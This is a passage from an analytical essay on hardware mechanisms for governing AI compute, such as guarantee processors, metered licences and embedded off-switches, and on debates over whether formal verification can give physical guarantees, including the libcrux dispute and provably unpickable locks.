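The guarantee processor is a smaller chip that reads the AI chip's data, checks it against the rules and signs statements with a secret key. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to double-check the work of one of that chip's 192 processing units. Its makers could publish the whole design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets, and outsiders could compare the design with scans of finished processors picked at random. For more security, a device could carry three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result, so that no single dishonest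 factory could falsify it.

The interlock sits on the only path into the AI chip, so all data and instructions must pass through it. It lets the guarantee processor record the traffic, encrypt what leaves and stop what the rules forbid. Without an interlock, the guarantee processor would depend on measurements that an attacker could falsify more easily.

An interlock closer to the AI chip can check more data but also has to process more. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 with the wider network. At roughly 75 operations per byte, encrypting these flows would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power. Petrie and Aarne favour placing the interlock on the connection to the wider network, because another company could build it into a network card and fit it to existing servers. The card would miss traffic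 between neighbouring chips unless it also read the chips' memory, and a sophisticated attacker might falsify those readings. Samar Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, says in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it is an open question how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic went through a guarantee processor.

The secure enclosure surrounds these parts and has seals or sensors that reveal an attempt to open it. It could hold one chip or a whole rack. A rack-sized enclosure is easier to design, but hardware fails often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. If technicians have to keep opening the enclosures, an attacker can disguise tampering as a repair. Manufacturers could instead seal spare chips inside, if the software can work around a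 failed chip.

The tamper response erases the device's secret keys when the sensors detect an intrusion. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The designers keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A government that controlled the rule updates could stop a foreign data centre's chips from working, but it could not use the tamper response to destroy them.

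### One training job from start to finish

Suppose a developer has 10,000 flexHEG chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and the rules forbid using more than 10^26 operations to train a model. At full speed, the chips would reach the limit after about 116 days. The job could go as follows:

1. The developer declares which chips will exchange data. Each chip restarts with an empty memory, and its interlock sets a counter to zero.
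2. The guarantee processors share encryption keys only with the declared chips, so no other chip can read the traffic.
3. The developer loads the program and the training data. The interlock records a hash of the data, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data.
4. During training, each interlock counts its own chip's operations and attaches its log of counts to everything the chip sends.
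5. If the next operation would take the total past 10^26, the guarantee processor blocks it.
6. If training ends below the limit, the guarantee processor signs a certificate for the finished model.

The log prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. The interlocks instead list each chip separately and record the highest count reported for each. A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, so the total is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

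A developer could also try to cheat by training up to the limit, exporting the unfinished model and loading it into a new job as "data". To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would require large inputs to come with an auditor's approval or evidence that they had existed for some time, perhaps three months. Reaching 10^27 operations would then take ten jobs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and get 30 months.)

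The certificate can contain the whole log or only confirm that the total was below 10^26, and the developer can choose who sees it. Its accuracy depends on how the interlock counts. The interlock might use the AI chip's own performance counters, the code sent to the chip or the power the chip draws, and each of these can give a wrong total. The guarantee processor can check some of the chip's work by repeating a random sample of the calculations.

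A GPU that accepts only proof-carrying code would reject a bad program before running it. The guarantee processor in this example only counts what the program has done so far, so the developer can use ordinary software without proofs. But a refusal may come after months of expensive work. A developer could avoid this by declaring the entire calculation in advance for the device to check, but that isn't possible for programs whose later steps depend on earlier results.

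### Three strengths of guarantee

FlexHEG hardware can report a fact, enforce a fixed limit or enforce rules that authorised parties can update.

| What the device does | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a fact | It certifies that training a model took fewer than 10^26 operations | The owner breaks the rule and shows no certificate |
| Enforces a fixed limit | It never joins a cluster of more than a certain number of chips | Someone finds a loophole that nobody can close |
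| Enforces updatable rules | It blocks large training runs that lack the approvals currently required | The people who control the updates misuse them or lose their keys |

A device that only reports facts needs less physical protection than one that enforces a rule. Tampering only has to leave evidence, because an owner who wants others to believe the device's certificates has a reason not to get caught. If the device enforces a rule, the owner may be willing to break that rule openly, so the enclosure must disable the AI chip before the owner can disconnect the guarantee processor.

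Fixed limits can also protect the owner. The four flexHEG designers suggest a "baseline ruleset" that would always permit some safe uses, such as running an approved model, even if a government withdrew permission for everything else. But if the approved model later turned out to be dangerous, the authorities would have no reliable way to withdraw it. The baseline also has to leave the authorities some influence while permitting enough to be worth having.

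The designers also describe binding commitments, in which owners choose a rule and lock their own devices into it for a fixed period. Two rival companies could each commit to staying within a training limit for a year, and each could check that the other had done so. Neither could cancel early, but neither would have to give a third party permanent control over its chips.

### Who could change the rules

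The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner, a national regulator or a group of governments. Petrie and Aarne describe a quorum system in which an update needs valid signatures from at least k of n keyholders.

Suppose seven governments hold keys and an update needs five signatures. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the update and checks each signature against the hash and the signer's public key. It ignores unknown signers, counts each government only once, and accepts the update when it has five valid signatures. Any three governments can therefore block an update by refusing to sign. In general, if there are n keyholders and an update needs k signatures, any n − k + 1 keyholders can block it. Raising k makes it harder to force through a bad rule but also harder to repair a security flaw quickly.

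Smaller changes could need fewer signatures. For example, four governments might be enough to move a training limit within an agreed range, while replacing the software would still take five. An update could also change the keyholders or the number of signatures required, so a quorum could use one vote to make itself very hard to replace.

A provable meta-contract could also restrict what a new rule contains, but a quorum only shows that enough keyholders approved it. With a quorum alone, the devices would accept a change that removed every limit if five of the seven governments voted for it.

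Owners might also refuse to install an update they disliked. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose making each chip depend on a temporary licence that specifies the oldest software version allowed. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months before the chip stops working.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes joint control of training runs as speculative, because no prototype exists and nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if one keyholder failed to respond. Even a well-designed quorum could not bind a country that makes its own AI chips, because that country could start making them without guarantee processors.

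### Metered licences

Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and receives a licence for 10^21 operations. It can run for 10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, and then stops unless someone renews the licence. If it runs at 40% of full speed, the same licence lasts about 29 days, because the meter counts operations, not time.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a circuit that works this way. It keeps a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the chip receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation. While the allowance is zero, the circuit blocks a function that the chip needs. To get a licence, the circuit generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the licensing authority, usually through the owner. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature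 with a public key built into its wiring. An old licence won't work unless the new random number matches an earlier one, which has a probability of about 10^−25.

The chip stops unless it has a valid licence, because a remote "off" signal would be unreliable. An owner could block the signal by keeping the chip offline, but cannot create a valid licence without the authority's secret key. Someone could deliver the licence on a storage device, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

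Metered licences are a version of throttled AI, an idea the physicist Anthony Aguirre called crypto-fed computation. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a proof that such a chip could not run without its tokens. Petrie instead relies on circuits too numerous and varied for an attacker to defeat on a large scale.

A meter on each chip does not by itself limit the size of a training job. If 10,000 chips each receive the licence in the example, together they can perform 10^25 operations in 11.6 days. The EU's AI Act counts a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 operations. To limit the whole job, the authority would have to know which chips were working together, or the chips would need logs like those in the flexHEG design.

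Owners might also save up their allowances by leaving chips idle, then use them all after the authority had stopped issuing licences. Shorter licences would reduce this reserve but make an interruption in the supply of licences more dangerous. Petrie suggests making them valid for days, to leave time for repairs if the connection to the authority fails. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a gentler scheme that would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal speed instead of stopping it.

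### Embedded off-switches

If a single circuit enforced the licence, an attacker could concentrate on it. Petrie therefore proposes putting thousands of independent "security blocks" in every AI chip, each with its own allowance and a small but necessary function, such as adding numbers or directing data. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

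A computer's defenders usually have to fix every flaw, while an attacker needs to find only one. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without breaking the logic around them. The argument is persuasive for attacks that alter circuits one at a time, but a flaw in the shared design could defeat every copy at once, and a stolen licensing key could unlock them all. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block and splitting control of the keys among independent parties.

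One of the alternative blocks uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows, and each monthly licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Trying all 2^25 combinations at one per second would take about a year.

That estimate assumes that the attacker keeps working on the same request. If restarting the chip produced a new request, the attacker could make one guess at each. The attacker would know each bit half the time and guess it correctly half of the remaining time, so each bit would be right with probability 3/4, and all 50 bits with probability (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million. At one attempt per second, success would take about three weeks on average. A designer could prevent this by making each block keep its request until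 it receives the right answer, but an estimate of security can depend on small details like this one.

Petrie's main threat model is a secret billion-dollar project outside government to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats defending against a nation-state that openly attacks the chips as a more ambitious goal. Unlocking a few chips at great expense would not defeat the design's purpose, because a few chips cannot train a frontier model.

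In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari compares this design with two others. A flexHEG enclosure is easier to harden than blocks spread across a chip, but it makes the guarantee processor a single point of failure. Adapting the performance counters in existing GPUs would be cheapest, but GPU makers designed the counters for debugging, and an owner might alter the readings through the chip's low-level software. Ansari would use the counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

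### Cost, time and unfinished engineering

For a finished device, Petrie and Aarne give a rough budget instead of a price estimate. They guess that developers would tolerate an extra 1–2% in typical cases and 5% if regulations required it, while strong political support might make 20% acceptable. They expect a serious research programme to cost between $10 million and $100 million. Their estimates for its four main projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years:

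| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| An enclosure that shows evidence of tampering | 2–10 |
| A guarantee processor with a public design | 12–44 |
| A way to record and check what the chips compute | about 24 |
| Automatic checks of those records against the rules | 14 or more |

The system would also have to be integrated with real data centres. If that went smoothly, it could be deployed through network cards or software updates within two to four years.

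Building the parts into new AI chips would be more secure but slower. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, the changeover would end between late 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction.

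That looks very optimistic now. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed flexHEGs, on-chip meters and embedded off-switches in a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power use, but it covers only a small part of the full design.

Certification is also incomplete. FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic devices, sets demanding requirements for physical protection at its top level, and Petrie and Aarne found four products on sale in 2025 that met them. These products do not have to shed as much heat as an AI chip, which can produce more than a kilowatt. The flexHEG designers report that no comparable standard exists for AI chips, so a government could not yet require a certified one.

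The licensing system would create new dangers. If someone destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, all the chips that depended on them would stop permanently. A faulty security block could shut down a legitimate user's chips. Countries that helped design the hardware could plant subtle weaknesses in it, and Petrie and Aarne concede that these may be very hard to rule out.

### What this approach gives up and what it gains

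Tests and certification cover only the attacks somebody tried, so this approach gives up a proof's coverage of every case its model allows. Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can probably break the best enclosures now available, and say it is hard to estimate what breaking each additional device would cost. Tegmark and Omohundro would reject the approach because of that uncertainty.

The approach also protects a large group of devices better than any one of them. Suppose an owner tampers with 500 chips out of 10,000, and an inspector who can always recognise tampering examines 60 at random. The inspector has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one of the 500. If the owner tampers with only one chip, the chance of finding it is just 0.6%. Missing one chip may be acceptable for a limit on huge training jobs, which need thousands of chips, but it is much more worrying if one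 compromised chip is enough to steal a model's weights.

Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are supposed to catch what the hardware misses. They make sense against a company or government that fears exposure. But they rely on human guards, which Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to avoid.

In exchange, flexHEGs can help to enforce rules that nobody knows how to write formally. A regulator could audit a company, decide that its safety practices were adequate and issue a licence, and the chip would only have to check the licence. Engineers can also correct mistakes after the devices are in use. An incomplete version can still be useful, so a data centre could start with seals, cameras and signed logs and add stronger protection later.

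Engineers can still use proofs for some parts. The security software on some small control processors inside Nvidia's GPUs already appears to be formally verified, according to Petrie and Aarne. The program that counts signatures on a rule update would be another good candidate, because it is short and its purpose is easy to state. A proof could rule out an update with too few valid signatures, provided the processor ran the program correctly and the keys stayed secret.

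## The case against trusting proofs about physical devices

In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification won't give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He accepts that proofs about software are valuable, but he doesn't accept that they extend to machines and people. He says nobody has proved such a guarantee for an engineered system in use. A proof that a drone could not hurt anyone would be worth a lot of money, so he would expect some proofs like this to exist already if they were practical.

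One of Dickson's examples is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs. Their result did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer that ran the software. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

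Omohundro replied in the discussion below the essay, agreeing with most of the specific points but drawing a different conclusion. People rarely use formal methods today because the work is laborious. He expects AI to greatly reduce that work while much more powerful attackers make formal methods necessary.

### Proofs concern symbols, not objects

Dickson names five limitations. The first is that a proof works on a system of symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for the things engineers build. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. His example is self-driving cars, where lives are at stake and companies have spent heavily. Developers use formal methods on the software's internal model of the road, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

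Omohundro answered that the rules exist. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience. Experiments support this combined theory up to energies of about 10^11 electron volts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electron volts.

Other participants doubted that this helps. One of them estimated that supercomputers can calculate only nuclei with about two protons and neutrons in total from the basic equations, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. Engineers get from nuclei to steel or silicon through a chain of approximations, many fitted to experiments. The participant who defended Carroll's claim in most detail had worked on simulating molecules, and he agreed that the claim probably doesn't solve the problem for formal verification.

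So the reply holds for the laws of nature but not for engineering. An attacker is very unlikely to open a lock by exploiting undiscovered physics. But a proof about the lock would use approximate equations for metal and friction, and in practice we can't use the Standard Model to work out how wrong those equations are for a particular lock.

Omohundro was more convincing when he said that a proof can bound a system's behaviour without predicting it. His example was a weight on an ideal spring. The total energy E never changes, and stretching the spring by a distance x stores energy kx²/2, where k is the stiffness. The stored energy cannot exceed E, so the weight stays within √(2E/k) of its resting position however long it moves. With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres.

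This shows that guarantees about physical systems don't have to be short-lived, but the limit still depends on its assumptions. If wear halves the spring's stiffness, the same energy can carry the weight 14 centimetres. An engineer can allow for that by proving the limit for the weakest spring that would pass inspection. It is harder to allow for someone who pushes the weight, because that person chooses how hard to push.

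The same difficulty came up over bridges. Omohundro pointed out that design rules make the world's roughly five million bridges very reliable. A computer could prove that a new design follows the rules. A critic replied that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and exploit a weakness the rules don't cover. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice probably would not withstand a powerful adversary. A proof that a design follows the rules would still catch carelessness and corruption, but the 2023 paper was mainly about powerful adversaries.

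### Harm that is too complicated to model

The second limitation Dickson describes is complexity. Tegmark and Omohundro had imagined an AI system that would release a biochemical design only with a proof that it was safe for humans. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do would require simulating the virus and a human body together over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

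Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing software, makes the same complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likens the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The third limitation is that even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting conditions. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct the map by hand. At that rate, a complete brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

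Omohundro replied that a DNA synthesiser doesn't have to understand biology. It could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a body that approves sequences, and the proof would cover only the signature check and the protection against tampering. This answers both limitations for the device, but there is no longer a proof that the sequence itself is safe. The signature shows only that the body approved the sequence, and an attacker can deceive or bribe its members.

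Another participant pointed out that advocates had also proposed a more modest rule, under which a synthesiser provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Checking a sequence against a list of them does not require a model of the human body, but the list would not include new pathogens.

Some kinds of harm may have no usable definition. Dickson mentions misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. Young still proposes a remedy close to Omohundro's, with physical limits that hold regardless of the software's state.

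### What AI can speed up, and what a buyer can check

Dickson's fourth limitation is that AI is unlikely to do the difficult work in time. He expected AI to become good at finding proofs, but thought the real obstacles were modelling the world and writing specifications. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems, so he doubted that adding many more workers of human ability would change much soon. He concluded that only superintelligence would help enough, and that it would arrive too late.

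Omohundro expects AI systems to translate textbooks and engineering manuals into formal languages, and one group has begun to do this for chemical physics in Lean. A computer could then check a design against the textbook. But someone would still have to measure a particular chip to find out whether the textbook describes it correctly.

Dickson's distinction has held up well, since the striking proofs of 2025 and 2026 were about mathematics and software. His conclusion about superintelligence is more speculative, because AI could make modelling and measurement much cheaper long before it surpassed people at everything.

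The fifth limitation is that a buyer cannot easily check whether a proof applies to a particular machine. Omohundro regards easy checking as one of the main benefits of proof. Dickson objects that, even after checking the proof, a buyer must confirm that the machine matches it, with the same wiring, no back doors and no manufacturing faults. An inspector might have to take the machine apart, and giving inspectors that much access would create new security risks. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the machine at all.

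Attestation helps only if the user can trust the hardware that signs the statement. Omohundro would add reliable records of how each component was made and maintained, and a formal "digital twin" of every machine. But a twin is another model, and somebody has to keep it accurate. Each machine therefore still has to be inspected, however many people have checked the proof. One sceptic offered to bet that a provably unpickable lock would fail in design, fail in manufacture or be picked.

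### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds separates four things that people often conflate: the properties that should always hold, the specification of what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. For a lock, the property might be that nobody enters without the right key. The specification describes how the mechanism should move, the implementation is the detailed design, and reality is the piece of metal in the door. A mistake can occur between any two of these.

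Hatfield-Dodds criticises *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper that Dalrymple co-wrote. The paper proposes using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves an AI system safe relative to both. He thinks this leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

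Moving a problem into the assumptions of a formal model can be worthwhile. The model's designers have to write down assumptions they might otherwise leave unstated, and engineers can then test them one at a time. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof adds no evidence that the assumptions are true.

Many of those assumptions are about people. Omohundro brought up the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers. Six people died, and a new bridge will cost an estimated $1.7 billion. He asked whether better engineering could have guaranteed that a loss of power like this would not lead to disaster.

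Another participant listed what has to go right for a ship to miss a bridge. Engineers have to design a safe ship, managers have to keep its safety features, and shipwrights have to follow the design. The operator has to follow the manuals for years, and nothing can happen that the designers failed to consider. The participant thought formal verification would help mainly with the design, and suspected that the fault was not in the design. On this view, safety depends on the whole system, including the company that owns the ship.

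Omohundro agreed about today's world, where people cut corners and sell defective parts. He hopes that robots will do much of the physical work in the future, with formal rules governing each ship from its raw materials to its repairs. The model would then include the shipyard, but the designers would have far more to model correctly.

For physical failures, he again proposed a limit on their probability, along with designs that contain the damage. This reply works for random faults. If synthesisers wrongly accepted one in every billion forbidden orders, and 10,000 machines each received 100 forbidden orders a day, they would together make about one mistake every 1,000 days. A regulator could decide whether that was tolerable, or require two independent checks.

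But attackers can deliberately cause failures that are rare in normal use. Omohundro's own example is Rowhammer, an attack that accesses certain memory cells over and over until bits in neighbouring cells flip. An error rate measured in normal use would not predict the error rate during the attack. Dickson therefore thinks that only a guarantee very close to certainty would be of much interest for a device like a DNA synthesiser. Omohundro's answer is to state every guarantee relative to a threat model, which is reasonable as long as the threat model includes attacks like Rowhammer.

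### Harm to somebody else's server

A supporter of proof-carrying code raised another objection in the same discussion. A program that sends only ordinary requests could still trigger an unknown fault in an old database server on the other side of the world. A programmer can prove that a program never overflows a buffer or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, and it may in time be practical to prove that a large program does exactly what its owner wants. But such proofs would not rule out triggering a fault in someone else's server.

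The two claims have different logical forms:

- For every input, the program's output is one that the rule permits.
- For every input, and for every system that receives the program's output, the output does not harm that system.

To prove the first claim, a programmer needs only the program, the rule and a description of the machine that runs it. Proving the second also requires an exact description of every system that might receive the output, including any undiscovered faults. The commenter thought biology posed a much harder version of the same problem, with the human body in place of the server.

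Omohundro's main answer is to make the rest of the infrastructure secure. If the owner of a database proves that no request can corrupt it, nobody has to prove that no other program will ever send a harmful one. The proof is then the job of the person who can examine the database's server. This doesn't protect people whose servers remain unverified, and Omohundro expects a difficult transition in which people may die.

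A device can also limit what its programs can send. If a program can only answer yes or no, it is easy to check both answers against a known receiver. A program that can write any message to any server is much more useful, but no one can realistically check everything it might send.

The objection therefore defeats a rule that a program must do no harm anywhere, at least while the program can communicate freely with unverified systems, but not a rule that the program must stop after a certain number of operations, because that rule concerns only the chip that runs it.

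### Harmless programs that a checker must refuse

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that no automatic checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever deletes a file. The same is true of any other property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others don't.

No checker can always determine whether a program will delete a file. Suppose we add an instruction to delete a file to the end of a calculation that deletes none. The new program deletes a file if and only if the calculation finishes. A perfect checker for deletion would therefore reveal whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every calculation. So a checker that always gives a verdict and never approves a harmful program must refuse some harmless ones.

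Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, construct a program that such a checker cannot approve. In the simplest version, the checker judges whether programs always finish, and the program begins by running the checker on its own code. It then runs forever if the checker approves it and stops at once otherwise. A checker that never makes mistakes can't approve this program, because the program would then run forever. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the checker can prove this in a few lines.

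Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an AI system that is never wrong, and that people accept as never wrong, cannot solve every problem that people can. They add that looser definitions of safety and trust may be good enough in practice.

Omohundro's reply is that nobody has to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design programs that are easy to verify. If a programmer cannot prove that a search will finish, the program can count its steps and give up after a billion. The proof is then short. A similar counter would even make Panigrahy and Sharan's program acceptable, because its loop would end whatever the checker answered. (Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real chip has.)

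This reply succeeds because a chip can safely refuse any program it cannot verify. The theorem does not establish how many useful programs a checker would refuse, and for AI the number could be large. Hatfield-Dodds considers neural networks intractable to verify, since even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact also may not apply to the program that actually runs, and the unpredictable order of a GPU's arithmetic makes this problem worse.

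Omohundro would ask the AI system to write a simpler program for the task, with a proof, and run that program instead. One critic thought that anyone who did this for every potentially dangerous use would fall far behind competitors. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. These practical objections are much stronger than the one based on Rice's theorem, though their strength depends on how well AI systems learn to write such programs.

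### The libcrux dispute

Cryptographic software should suit formal verification well, because published standards define exactly what much of it must compute. The company Cryspen has formally verified parts of its cryptographic library, Libcrux. One part implements ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026), a rival consultancy, announced five new flaws in Cryspen's libraries. It also criticised Cryspen for quietly fixing an earlier flaw, reported in November 2025, that produced wrong results on some machines. One of the new flaws allowed a counter to return to zero, so the software encrypted different messages with the same supposedly unique number. Depending on the cipher, an attacker could use this to read or forge messages.

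Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan responded a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), writing that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. He described two recent bugs, both in unverified parts. He had introduced one of them himself, in code that replaced a special processor instruction, and his test machines never ran that code.

He also described an older library, used in Firefox and Linux, with 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Over nine years, most of its bugs appeared in the connecting code, although the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. He argued that verification lets reviewers concentrate on a much smaller area, but that they still have to trust the compiler and the proof tools.

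Symbolic Software answered the same day with three errors in the specifications and proofs themselves. One was in the specification of decompression, which turns a d-bit number y into a larger number. The standard multiplies y by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Adding half the divisor before rounding down has this effect, so the formula is:

⌊(3,329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

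Cryspen's specification always added 1,664, which is the right number for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. For d = 1 and y = 1, the correct result is 1,665, but the specification gives 2,496. (Symbolic Software overstates the error slightly. It claims that every input gives a wrong result at five values of d, but at d = 11 the formula is right for 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including zero.)

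The specification of encryption left out a conversion and so added two polynomials written in incompatible forms. The third error was in a proof, which relied on a claim that certain 12-bit numbers would always fit into a single bit, although such numbers can be as large as 4,095.

In the first two cases, the running code was correct and the specification was wrong. A sound checker would have exposed the mismatch, because correct code cannot meet a specification that requires a different answer. It would also have rejected the false claim in the third case. According to Symbolic Software, the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. It skipped some modules by default because they were slow to verify, and nothing in the project's files turned on the full check. Cryspen's documentation still listed the module with the false claim as fully verified.

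Bhargavan had written that every change must be verified again before the developers accept it. That is hard to reconcile with Symbolic Software's account, unless a run that skips proofs counts as verification.

The count of flaws later grew. In *Verification Theatre*, a preprint from Symbolic Software, Kobeissi (2026) describes thirteen, nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed in how clearly they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) gives a total of sixteen across six projects. According to a critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto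 Flaw*, only 58.4% of deployed ML-KEM code has checked proofs.

Bhargavan is right that most of the flaws were outside the verified code. Verification also had a clear success. According to his slides for the OpenSSL Conference, work on libcrux uncovered KyberSlash, a flaw in other libraries that could reveal secret information through the time a division took. But Cryspen had described proofs as complete when its system had not checked them. Symbolic Software blames this on how Cryspen presented its work, and still considers formal verification valuable when people apply it honestly.

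Libcrux users had to trust Cryspen's claim that the proofs had passed. A chip that ran the checker itself, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, would have refused code that depended on an unchecked proof, so this part of the dispute supports their design. The chip would not have caught a wrong specification if the programmers had made the same mistake in the code. A proof about the verified modules also would not have prevented the bug in the code that replaced a processor instruction, because that code lay between those modules and the machine.

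## Does a proof about a design hold for the object that is built? Locks and processors

A mechanical lock, with no software and only a few moving parts, is one of the simplest devices in Tegmark and Omohundro's table. In their 2024 list of projects, Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested using AI systems to check existing lock designs and invent new ones that provably cannot be picked. If a proof about a design can hold for a manufactured object at all, a lock should be a good place to show it.

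### A specification for a lock

In ordinary English, the rule might be that the lock opens if and only if someone uses the correct key. The "if" half means that the correct key works, and the "only if" half means that nothing else does. A useful lock has to satisfy both, since even a lock welded shut satisfies the "only if" half. The "if" half is hard to guarantee because anyone can put glue in the keyhole.

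To make the rule formal, a designer has to describe the key. Suppose the correct key has five cuts with heights k₁ to k₅, and someone inserts an object with heights x₁ to x₅. No machine cuts metal exactly, so the lock has to accept small errors, say up to 0.1 mm:

the lock opens if and only if |xᵢ − kᵢ| ≤ 0.1 mm for every i from 1 to 5

A computer could check a design against this rule, but the rule doesn't specify what counts as a key. Any object with the right heights satisfies it, including a stolen key, a copy made from a photograph and a tool with adjustable heights. In the discussion of the project list, one participant asked whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with movable cuts and pressure sensors, would count as a pick. Under the rule, the device is a correct key whenever its cuts are at the right heights.

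Picking also needs a definition, because the formula describes a single object with five fixed heights, but a burglar can use several tools in turn, knock the lock sharply or drill through it. Omohundro replied that for the most important infrastructure, the threat model should include every agent that obeys the laws of physics. Such agents include people who cut through locks with angle grinders. His usual defence against them is to detect tampering and erase secret keys, which protects information but doesn't keep a door shut.

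"Opening" a lock could mean turning the cylinder, moving the bolt or swinging the door open. A proof about the cylinder would not cover someone who reaches the bolt another way. In a comment on Hackaday's *Defeating The Works By Design's Unpickable Lock* (2026), a reader describes electronic office locks with exposed wires running to the part that opens the door.

### How an ordinary lock reveals its key

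In a common pin lock, a row of spring-loaded pins stops a cylinder from turning. The correct key lifts every pin to the height at which it no longer blocks the cylinder. If the parts were perfect, all the pins would block equally until the last one was in place. But real pins and holes differ slightly in size and position, so when someone tries to turn the cylinder, one pin usually takes most of the force. A skilled picker can feel when that pin stops blocking and the force moves to another.

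This makes the lock much weaker than its number of possible keys suggests. A lock with five pins and ten possible heights for each has 10^5 = 100,000 combinations. Finding the right one by trying whole combinations would take about 50,000 attempts on average, but testing each pin separately would take at most 5 × 10 = 50.

A proof based on the exact dimensions in the drawing would miss the problem, because the drawing doesn't show the small differences. A proof that allowed for them could also miss it if it covered only the rule about heights, because a successful picker gets all the pins to the right heights, just as the key does. The picker can do this because the lock gives away information about those heights.

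Omohundro's remedy is to separate the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks it. Today's locks sense and check the key together, so a burglar can touch the parts that hold information about the correct key. In the designs he prefers, the part a burglar can reach would hold no such information.

The specification could then include a rule about information. Let Obs(a, k) stand for everything a burglar can see, hear, feel or measure after making attempt a on a lock whose correct key is k. For every attempt a, and every pair of keys k and k′ for which the attempt fails, the rule would be:

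Obs(a, k) = Obs(a, k′)

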